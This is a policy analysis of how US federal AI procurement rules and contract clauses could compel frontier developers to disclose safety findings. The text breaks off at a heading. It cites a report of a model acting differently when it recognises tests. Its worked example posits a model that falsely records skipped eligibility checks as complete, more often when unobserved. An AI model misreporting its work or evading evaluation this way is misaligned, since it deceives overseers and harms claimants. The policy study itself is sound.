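# Government purchasing terms as a way to obtain AI safety research from vendors

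## How governments buy AI, and what a vendor could be asked to share

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. Standing rules govern who may bid, how officials choose among the bids, and what the supplier owes after it signs. US federal agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) under these rules. Some of the sellers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

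The same companies do much of the leading research on how such models fail and what makes them safer. Here, a safety finding means anything a developer learns from that research. Outsiders mostly see a safety finding only when the developer chooses to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally comes with a launch, and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Five months later Anthropic reported, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model sometimes recognised when it was being tested, and that it behaved somewhat worse in some settings when researchers suppressed that recognition. No federal rule required Anthropic to publish its finding or OpenAI to write a report.

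A government that buys from these companies could require disclosure as a condition of sale. Whether it does, and how much vendors would then disclose, depends first on how a U.S. federal requirement reaches a vendor.

### From a statute to a signed contract

A vendor's duty usually begins with an act of Congress or a presidential executive order that instructs federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, turns the instruction into a memorandum with deadlines. Rule-writers then put the substance into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing across the executive agencies, or into one agency's supplement to it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the rest of the government, has a supplement known as the GSAR. The regulation prescribes a standard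 contract term, called a clause. A contracting officer inserts the clause in a solicitation, the document that invites offers, and then in the contract, which binds the vendor only once the vendor signs it.

Congress and the White House have each prompted OMB to set rules for buying AI. The Advancing American AI Act directed OMB to find a way to keep federal AI contracts in line with federal AI guidance. OMB's director responded in April 2025 with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies 270 days to revise their purchasing procedures. A July 2025 executive order on "unbiased" AI led to a second memorandum that December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported. The first memorandum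 excludes AI that agencies buy as part of a national security system, and the second leaves those systems to other policy, so much of what the Pentagon buys falls under separate rules.

An OMB memorandum binds agencies but not their vendors. According to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* (2025), a law firm's briefing for contractors, only changes to the FAR and the agency supplements can make such directives binding on companies. An agency can bind a single vendor sooner, through the terms of a contract. The revised opening part of the FAR, set out in the Department of Energy's *Federal Acquisition Regulations System* (2025), lets purchasing staff use any strategy that serves the government's interest, provided that the FAR does not address it and no law, order or regulation forbids it. A contracting officer who wanted a developer's test results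 could therefore try to negotiate for them now. However, the same text directs officials to buy commercial products as much as possible in preference to "Government-unique solutions", and a custom research-sharing term looks much like one.

Several smaller rules in that part of the FAR would affect a disclosure duty. Changes apply to solicitations issued on or after their effective date. A contracting officer may add them to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor gets something in return, so the government would have to bargain to add a new duty to today's contracts before they are renewed. FAR sections that no statute requires expire after four years unless the FAR Council, the four-member body that issues the regulation, renews them. The FAR also may not require a contractor to certify anything unless a statute specifically allows it, which would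 complicate a clause requiring a vendor to certify that it had withheld no safety findings.

Requirements also weaken between a presidential order and the signed contract. The July 2025 order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's later clause for language models mostly dropped that phrase and required vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, took the change as a sign of how unworkable the original demand was, in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. A presidential order that developers share their safety research might likewise become a contractual promise to make reasonable efforts to share some of it.

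### Four instruments

A **class deviation** is an agency's authorised departure from the acquisition rules for a class of contracts. An agency can use a deviation at once, while formal rulemaking takes months at best because it requires publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule. When an agency wants its own departure from the FAR, the FAR Council has five business days to answer, and the agency may go ahead if the Council doesn't respond in that time.

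The largest recent use of class deviations is the rewrite of the FAR. President Trump ordered the rewrite on 15 April 2025, and OMB issued its implementing memorandum on 2 May. The FAR Council then posted model text on a website, without formally publishing it in the Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to adopt each piece by class deviation, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Virtually all of them did. By September 2026, the Council had begun only eight of the 12 formal rulemakings needed to make the text permanent, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By then, agencies had been buying for many months under rules that had not gone through notice and comment.

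GSA took the same route with its clause for language models, issuing it as a class deviation on 28 September 2026. Use of the clause was optional immediately and compulsory in new GSA solicitations from 19 October. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses 2026), the memorandum that set up GSA's system of deviations, each deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. An administration could therefore add a disclosure clause within weeks, and its successor could drop it about as fast.

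The device can also set conditions on how a company behaves, not just on what it delivers. In March 2026 the President ordered agencies, by executive order, not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity programmes. The FAR Council revised its model text to match, and GSA adopted the revision by class deviation. A duty to share research would likewise apply to the vendor's conduct outside the product, though how far a President may go in imposing such conditions is disputed.

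A **commercial product** is something sold to the general public, which the government buys largely on the seller's usual terms. According to *Commercial Product and Service Definition*, a training document from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), the FAR definition covers items of a type that the public or private organisations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, if the seller has sold, leased or licensed them to the public or offered to. One example is a chatbot subscription that any firm can buy. The special rules for such purchases are meant to resemble the ordinary marketplace more closely, according to FAR section *12.201 General*, and the current rewrite would go further in that direction. The September 2026 proposal would title the section on buying commercial products "Requirement", according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors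 Should Watch* (2026).

The main difficulty in obtaining research through purchasing is that the rules tell officials to follow marketplace practice. A chatbot subscription comes with access, support and perhaps a security certificate, but ordinary customers don't get the developer's internal test results, so a clause demanding them would depart from that practice. Some government AI terms do still cover commercial products. GSA's clause applies to those in which a language model is a material feature. Vought's memorandum exempts only common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A product whose main purpose is AI is not exempt, even when anyone can buy it.

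An **other transaction agreement** is a defence agreement, often for a prototype, that is not subject to most procurement regulations. In June 2025 the Pentagon used one worth up to $200 million to have OpenAI build prototype AI tools. Since most standard clauses do not apply automatically, the two sides negotiate nearly everything. The Pentagon could write in a duty to share safety findings without any change to the FAR. It could also leave out duties that an ordinary contract would include, and outsiders may never learn what was agreed, because the text of such agreements is seldom public.

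A **flow-down** is a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. AI sales often need one because several companies may be involved. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives an example in which one company develops the model, another hosts it and a third, the integrator, builds it into the application that the agency uses. The government's contract may be with the integrator, which knows little about how the model behaved in the developer's laboratory. Without a flow-down, a disclosure clause in that contract would not bind the developer, which has the information.

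The final version of GSA's flow-down clause covers subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That approach makes sense for protecting government files but is poorly suited to obtaining safety findings, because whoever trained a model knows how it fails. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never handles the agency's data, the clause can miss the only firm that holds the research.

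### What a vendor could share, and with whom

Safety findings come in three kinds, and the differences matter when drafting contract terms. A **result** is a fact about a model's behaviour, such as how often it does something under given conditions. A **method** is a way of detecting or reducing a problem, such as a test design or a training technique. An **incident** is an event in real use. Developers lose fairly little by sharing results, apart from the embarrassment. A method may have commercial value, since rivals can copy it, and a contract that required a vendor to deliver one would have to address data rights, the government's licence to use, share or publish technical information that a vendor delivers. A duty to report incidents is the easiest to write, because each incident happened at a known place and time.

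Who receives the finding matters as much. The default recipient is the contracting officer, because that official has authority to sign, administer or terminate the contract. That authority gives the officer leverage, but the job doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. The officer should seek specialist advice as appropriate, but the general rules don't require the officer to pass a vendor's report to anyone who could use it.

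Government evaluators could use the research a vendor shares. The main US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Other developers could use the research too, especially if it is a method that might apply to the models they train. The public is the widest audience and includes independent researchers, journalists, people whose cases an agency decides with AI, and foreign competitors. A finding that helps an attacker defeat a model's safeguards might be best shared only with CAISI.

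A term can be strong on one of these dimensions and fail on the other. GSA's clause gives a vendor 72 hours to notify the contracting officer once it has actual knowledge of a material violation, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The duty is binding, but it covers one kind of event and requires notifying only that officer. Vought's memorandum ordered a shared repository open to every executive branch agency, but its intended contents are contract language, negotiated prices and buying tips, not developers' findings about their models. A count of "disclosure requirements" in federal AI policy would include both provisions, though neither would have brought a frontier developer's research to someone able to build on it.

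### The example finding

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a language model to a federal agency that pays benefits. In internal tests, the developer's researchers give the model lists of eligibility checks to run and find that it sometimes skips a check but records it as complete. It does this in 1 run in 100 when its written reasoning shows that it has recognised a test, and in 8 runs in 100 otherwise. This result means that any safety score from tests the model recognises overstates its reliability.

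Over the next few months, the researchers devise a training method that nearly closes the gap. Others can use it only if it comes with the training recipe and evidence that the model really cuts fewer corners, because this kind of training might instead teach a model to stop mentioning that it has noticed a test.

The incident occurs at the agency, which still runs the older version. While repairing an unrelated fault there, an engineer from the developer finds live case files in which checks that never ran are marked complete. Some claimants have lost payments as a result.

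Each piece of information is most useful to a different reader. The contracting officer needs to know about the incident, and could respond by suspending the system or demanding a repair. The claimants need to know about it too, but they have no contract with anyone. CAISI needs the result most, because the same bias may affect its own measurements of this model and of other companies' models. The method would be most useful to other developers, which are also the firms its inventor would least like to have it.

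The developer obtained the result and the method in its own laboratory, with its own money, and outside any federal contract. A clause limited to events "in the performance of" the contract would therefore cover the incident but not the result or the method.

The consequences of refusal differ at each stage. If a solicitation requires the result and the developer declines to share it, the developer loses the sale and the agency goes without the model. If the developer has signed a clause that covers the incident and doesn't report it, the developer is in breach, and the contracting officer may terminate the contract if he or she finds out. If no term covers the method, the developer can withhold it without penalty. The rest of this section applies the same case to the memoranda, clauses, agreements and bills, to determine whether the vendor would have to hand over the result, the method or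 the incident, who would receive it, and what would follow if the vendor refused.

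## The White House budget office's memoranda on buying AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 OMB has issued three memoranda on buying AI, and the first required agencies to seek the most safety information. President Biden's budget director signed that memorandum, M-24-18, in September 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, budget director Russell Vought's memorandum on efficient acquisition. In December 2025 the administration added M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's order on "unbiased" AI.

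### M-24-18 and the 72-hour incident report

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) set separate rules for AI that affected people's rights or safety and for general-purpose generative AI, such as a chatbot that an agency buys for many offices without knowing every use in advance.

For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies had to obtain the information they needed to monitor the system and manage its risks. OMB said this might include performance for different demographic groups, the source and quality of the training data, known limitations, and how much the vendor's test data overlapped with its training data, since overlap inflates test scores. Agencies had to consider each item but had to write it into the contract only if they needed it to satisfy a law or policy.

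OMB's term on incident reporting was firmer. As far as practicable, contracts had to require vendors to disclose serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or on another timely schedule that matched the severity. Each agency would decide what counted as serious. OMB's examples included unintended outcomes that directly harmed someone's rights, the loss of a mission-critical system, and loss of life. OMB also wanted agencies to help outside parties and the public find and report incidents, where appropriate.

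The generative AI rules came closest to requiring vendors to share safety research. Contracts had to require vendors to document their testing before and after release, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the steps they took to fix the problems they found. The documentation had to include red-teaming by third parties, and some of it was to be public where feasible. It had to be detailed enough for an agency to follow the reasoning and, if practicable, reproduce the results. OMB encouraged agencies to require that it cover specific risks, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, security violations, and false content. Agencies could count test documentation from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, towards compliance.

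OMB also told the council of agency chief AI officers to consider gathering vendors' disclosures, and any problems agencies had found in the models they bought, for every executive branch agency to use. Agencies were to publish such material where possible.

Almost none of these requirements had time to operate. Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to comply by 1 December 2024, but the generative AI terms applied only to solicitations issued, or options exercised, on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. The new administration rescinded the memorandum eleven days later, so there is no useful record of whether frontier developers would have accepted the red-teaming terms, negotiated weaker ones or turned down the contracts.

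### What M-25-22 kept and dropped

M-25-22 kept much of its predecessor's approach to testing. Vought required contract terms that let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which should be unavailable to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in live use. Vendors must give agencies the access and time needed for these evaluations. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

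The main text of M-25-22 has no term on vendor incident reporting or red-teaming results, and it omits M-24-18's list of risks. M-24-18 advised officials to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, while M-25-22 advises agencies only to consider requiring such notice.

A smaller change affects whether agencies can share test results. Under M-24-18, contracts for AI that affected rights or safety could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system and what the tests showed. M-25-22 protects only an agency's right to disclose this "internally", a word that the main text does not define. A vendor could therefore negotiate a term that keeps unfavourable test results from the public and, on a narrow reading, from other agencies, including CAISI.

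M-25-22 also relies on a new category, "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a companion memorandum issued the same day, defines it. The category replaced separate ones for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, health, or critical infrastructure. A model that helps decide who receives a benefit would almost certainly qualify.

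When practicable, an agency must disclose in the solicitation that a planned use is high-impact or likely to become so. It must also tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. OMB's one example is enough descriptive information for the agency to complete its own AI impact assessment. That is a much smaller request than asking for test results that an outsider could reproduce, and it concerns the agency's use of the model more than the model itself.

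The memorandum applied to solicitations issued and contracts extended from 30 September 2025. Agencies had until 29 December to update their internal procedures. OMB issued M-26-04 on 11 December, 18 days before that deadline.

### M-26-04, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. **Truth-seeking** requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. **Ideological neutrality** requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and that its developer not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the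 user prompts them or can readily see them.

M-26-04 turns these principles into purchasing steps. It covers every language model an agency procures, except those under free open-source licences, however the agency deploys it. Agencies must consider whether to apply the same rules to image generators and other kinds of model. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) noted in a briefing for contractors that the order called for guidance on these other systems. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

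An agency starts by requesting four things in the solicitation:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- model, system "and/or" data cards, the summary documents in which developers usually describe training, identified risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback on outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

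A frontier developer would normally have all four items ready before any agency asked. Only the cards are likely to contain a safety finding, and OMB noted that few vendors produce all three types of card.

The agency then decides whether its planned use calls for more documents, as public-facing models may. OMB described four groups of these. On training, an agency may ask what the developer did that affects factual accuracy, what its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) contain, what its filters block, and how it uses red-teaming to guard against bias. It may also ask which training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. On evaluations, it may ask for bias tests and certain benchmark scores. On enterprise controls, it may ask about tools that let it adjust or compare models, or see the sources behind an answer. On third-party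 modifications, a vendor that did not build the model may have to disclose the filters, instructions or training it added.

OMB limited these requests by telling agencies that any further request should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. It also advised them to avoid, where practicable, terms that compel a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data, "such as specific model weights". Protecting the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, is sensible because anyone who holds them can run the model, including a competitor or a hostile government. But "sensitive technical data" is broader than that one example, and a developer could apply the phrase to an unpublished training technique.

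OMB conceded that when an agency buys AI through a reseller, what the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. OMB told agencies to take this into account when they apply the rules.

To help with enforcement, OMB says agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. The label supports termination for default, in which the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, and can also expose the vendor to penalties for false statements. OMB had in mind a vendor that refuses to correct a violation after the agency has identified it.

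Agencies must include these requirements in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

M-26-04 mentions bias tests only among the further documents, which an agency may decide it doesn't need. Press coverage sometimes made the memorandum sound more demanding. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that the memorandum directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026), in a critique for the legal site Lawfare, objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Her first objection also applies to safety findings, because everything an agency receives under M-26-04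 is the vendor's own account.

### What reached the contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to bring their purchasing policies into line. The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), signed by two officials in late January, met the deadline. It requires contracting officers to make vendors supply enough information to judge compliance with the principles. Interior also wants, where applicable, sufficient rights in the vendor data used to train an acquired system. This request goes well beyond M-26-04, and a frontier developer would probably refuse it. The policy also suggests rewarding staff with recognition and bonuses for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up purchases, which gives officials little reason to delay a purchase over a missing test report.

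Other departments were late, judging by the dates on their documents. The Department of Housing and Urban Development signed its new clauses on 23 April and posted them on 20 May, according to the listing for HUD (2026). The Energy Department issued its instructions on 8 May, and the Pentagon followed on 20 October, more than seven months after the deadline. Some may have had unpublished interim instructions. Four departments are also too few to support a figure for the whole government.

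HUD wrote five clauses. One requires contractors to disclose every use of AI in what they deliver or do under the contract, along with the model's characteristics and training data sources. Another requires them to support regular monitoring and evaluation for as long as the system is in use.

The Energy Department's acquisition letter contains a complete clause that requires more safety information than M-26-04 does. The contractor must document known limitations and "failure modes", including subjects on which the model is less reliable, whether or not anyone asks. It must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content filters that are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of outputs. On request, it must describe its pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing, which the department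 did not limit here to testing for bias. The clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, so it is more likely to reach the developer than GSA's clause, whose reach depends on where government data goes.

Energy also specified that when a vendor fails to comply, the government sends written notice and sets a deadline for fixing the problem at the vendor's expense. If the vendor misses the deadline, the government may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history, or terminate the contract.

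The letter does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The department attributed this to the difficulty of applying the policy to basic and applied research. The clause therefore does not cover laboratories that employ some of the scientists best able to understand a safety finding.

The Pentagon issued templates instead of a fixed clause. John Tenaglia, head of its contracting policy office, sent them to the Army, Navy, Air Force and several commands. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by DefenseScoop, described three templates: a memorandum in which the office that wants the AI picks the transparency requirements for the purchase, solicitation language listing the documents vendors must provide, and contract language for the statement of work. Compliance with the order and M-26-04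 is mandatory, but officials may tailor the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, according to MeriTalk. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help supply the AI.

A contractor has 15 business days to respond after the department notifies it in writing of an apparent violation. If it then fails to take the required corrective action, the department can treat the failure as a breach of a material term. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. Uneven application would also affect disclosure, since one programme office may ask for evaluation results and another may accept a user guide.

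There is little evidence yet that any of this language has changed what a developer discloses. HUD and Energy both ordered contracting officers to insert their clauses, and Energy's order took effect immediately, but neither department's announcement names a solicitation or a vendor that has signed. When The Vanguard USA wrote about the Pentagon's templates, the first solicitations to use them had not yet been issued.

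For the exempt national security systems, OMB pointed agencies to the Pentagon's own strategy for responsible AI, among other policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined how defence projects follow the principles behind that strategy and surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the tenets come from a 2021 memo that the head of the GAO review described as short of a department instruction, and the division that teaches staff about them had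 filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A developer that sells into an exempt system is unlikely to face a firmer demand for safety findings from the Pentagon.

### Whether "model evaluations" could include safety tests

Under the broad heading "model evaluations", M-26-04 lists only the results and methods of bias evaluations, and benchmark scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" when a model faces ambiguous as opposed to straightforward questions. OMB introduced its whole list of further documents with "such as", so an agency may ask for a test that the list omits. OMB's instruction to focus on what is directly relevant to the two principles limits agencies more than the list does.

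Tests of whether a model gives a false account of its own work fit that instruction fairly well. If a user asks which checks the model ran and it answers untruthfully, it violates the first principle, which requires truthful replies. A vendor could object that the principle covers only prompts that seek factual information or analysis, and that an order to carry out a list of checks is a task. The wider reading seems better where the agency relies on the model's record of what it did, because that record is factual information, but nobody has tested this reading.

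Other safety research fits poorly under M-26-04's criteria of truthfulness and neutrality. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network has no evident bearing on either, nor does whether it resists being shut down, unless it also lies about resisting. M-24-18 explicitly named weapons information and security violations, while M-26-04 mentions red-teaming only as a protection against biased output.

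Agencies can still get safety test results through the minimum documents, because developers often report them in their system cards. The developer decides what to include, however. An agency that bought Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have received Anthropic's finding about test recognition, as would anyone else who read the card. An agency that wanted GPT-4.1 would have had to request a card, but M-26-04 does not require a developer to write one if none exists, and a data card might satisfy the memo's wording.

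A footnote in M-26-04 allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided that the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. Although the memorandum does not encourage it, an agency could announce that it will give credit for thorough safety testing, which would give developers that wanted the contract a reason to show their results.

### The example finding under the memoranda

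The benefits agency's use of its model in the example is high-impact, so the strictest parts of each memorandum apply. The model sometimes skips an eligibility check and records it as complete, and it does this more often when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

The incident would have been reportable under M-24-18 because claimants lost payments, which fits OMB's description of an unintended outcome that directly harms rights. The developer would have had about 72 hours to report it after its engineer found the false records. The successors contain no equivalent requirement. M-26-04 provides for reports from the agency's users to the vendor, and the Pentagon's 15 days begin only when the government sends a notice. Staff who open one of these files see every check marked complete, so they have no reason to send a notice. Energy's clause also relies on user reports, with summaries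 to the government on request. The vendor's engineer could discover the fault without triggering that duty, although the vendor would have to add the failure to its documentation.

Whether the agency got the result would depend on how the terms were drafted. Even M-24-18 might not have obtained it. Its red-teaming terms excluded generative AI bought for one specific job, which leaves the weaker duty to consider asking about "known limitations". Under M-26-04 the agency could ask for honesty benchmarks, but the contracting officer would need to know enough to ask. A system card written before the discovery would not include it, and OMB only told agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. Energy's clause fits best, because the contractor must document known failure modes without being asked, and skipping checks is one. It is less clear that the contractor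 must also disclose that its own test scores understate the problem.

M-25-22 gives the agency a chance to find the result itself. If the agency ran 1,000 trial cases that the model recognised as tests, it would expect the model to skip checks in about 10 of them, compared with about 80 in 1,000 live cases. The requirement that test data resemble live data helps only if the model cannot tell the two apart, and an agency that has not heard about the result has no particular reason to check whether it can.

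The method is the part a developer is least likely to share. M-26-04 lets an agency ask about steps taken after initial training that affect factual accuracy, which would include a technique that stops a model from falsifying its records. But a general description would probably satisfy the request, and the developer could cite the advice on sensitive technical data to withhold the details other developers would need to use the technique. Energy's clause requires notice of changes to architecture, training data, safety policies and filters, but not of a new training technique that leaves those unchanged.

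If the developer refuses to answer during the solicitation, the agency may be unable to confirm compliance with the principles and should then buy elsewhere. After the contract is signed, the developer risks termination under M-26-04 if it refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified, but the agency has nothing to identify if the developer does not disclose the result. If the developer does disclose it, the information goes to the purchasing agency, and neither M-25-22 nor M-26-04 requires that agency to send it to CAISI.

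## The General Services Administration's clause for language models

Each department that followed M-26-04 wrote terms for its own purchases. GSA's terms can also cover other agencies' purchases, because those agencies buy through GSA's contracts. The best known of these contracts is the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of vendors with pre-negotiated terms. GSA's clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through two drafts before GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026. The first draft was the most demanding of the three versions, mainly because it limited a vendor's power to decide how the government could use its model.

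### "Any lawful Government purpose"

GSA published that draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to Schedule contracts almost at once. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) expected this to happen in late March or April through a "refresh", an update to the standard Schedule solicitation. The law firm linked the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

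GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a vendor to give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA said this would not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model could therefore have kept any refusals it learned in training, but the vendor would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that existed only to enforce its usage policy.

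These terms could have prevented a developer from acting on its own safety findings. If its researchers learned after the sale that the model was unreliable for some lawful use, the developer could have warned the agency but could not have revoked the licence. The draft gave only the government the right to suspend use. It also required vendors to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened "safety guardrails", even though it barred them from enforcing some guardrails of their own.

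Industry objected, and GSA deferred the clause, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published a new version on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. The revision dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

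The June text introduced a new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which the final clause kept. GSA had narrowed the clause's subject from AI systems in general to the government's data inside language models, and most of the final clause's gaps on safety research result from that choice.

### The three texts compared

The table uses GSA's own text for the March draft and summaries for the later versions. *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), from the regulation tracker PolicyRisk, lists the June requirements, and the legal publisher Mondaq (2026) compares them with the final clause.

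| | Draft of 6 March | Revision of 17 June | Final clause, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | All GSA contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model will process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
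| **Vendor disclosures** | AI systems used, and changes made to comply with foreign or commercial rules, within 30 days of award; security incidents within 72 hours; documentation on request | Models used, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets a date; changes made for foreign law, within 30 days of award; incidents within 72 hours; documentation on request, with a trade-secrets exception | Changes made for foreign governments; material violations and security incidents within 72 hours; notice of model changes |
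| **Government testing** | Automated assessments at any time, including for safety | Automated assessments at any time | Automated assessments, including for safety |
| **Flow-down** | No separate flow-down; the contractor answers for its AI providers' compliance | Four supply-chain roles, including the model's developer, each with its own companion clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
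| **Intellectual property** | Government owns its data and custom developments; vendor keeps the base model | Adds protection for the vendor's existing "Background Data" | Adds protection for the vendor's methods, know-how and general improvements |
| **Remedies** | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; reasonable decommissioning costs after termination for breach of the "unbiased AI" principles | Suspension as before; notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination; a cap on decommissioning costs | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected order |
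| **Source** | GSA | PolicyRisk, Crowell & Moring, Mondaq | FedScoop, MeriTalk, Mondaq |

The June text came closest to binding a frontier developer directly. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the text's requirements would reach developers that had no contract with the government. The final clause lost much of that reach because its requirements flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

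### What vendors must now report

The final clause sets several deadlines, most of which start from events that have little to do with research. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. A contractor that only resells a model may not know until the developer tells it, so the 72 hours may not start for a long time.

Contractors must also report security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. According to Legal 500, they must preserve evidence for 90 days and use the reporting form of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber-defence agency. The clause covers incidents that affect a language model used in the contract and that may affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of government data. The June version covered any incident that affected a contractor or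 third party handling such data. Mondaq explained that GSA also cut duplicate paperwork by letting vendors satisfy the clause with reports filed under FedRAMP, the government's security-approval scheme for cloud services, if the reports contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time.

The clause also sets three deadlines for reporting changes to the model. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a "Material Change", such as adding or replacing a model. If a model's provider decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the provider's notice. A contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully.

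The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to requiring vendors to report a safety finding. Developers usually learn that an update has weakened a safeguard by testing the model before and after, so an honest notice would include part of a test result. The March draft required the notice to describe the change, its purpose, "the evaluation approach used" and any new limitations or trade-offs. But the term does not require developers to report a long-standing flaw they discover in an unchanged model. It also does not require anyone to test updates, and vendors that do less testing will have fewer findings to report.

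The rule on foreign governments requires a contractor to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign requirements. GSA intended this to expose foreign influence. The rule's literal wording also covers a developer that strengthened a safeguard to satisfy a foreign safety law, and an agency could learn something about how the model works from the disclosure. The March draft also covered changes made to comply with "commercial" frameworks, which could include ordinary industry standards.

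For models that reason, retrieve documents or take several actions before they answer, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available through the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented software interface that also provides an audit trail for administrators. MeriTalk reported that the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The March draft had called for more detail, including the reasons for sending a request to one model over another, and direct links to the sources behind an answer.

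### Documentation and trade secrets

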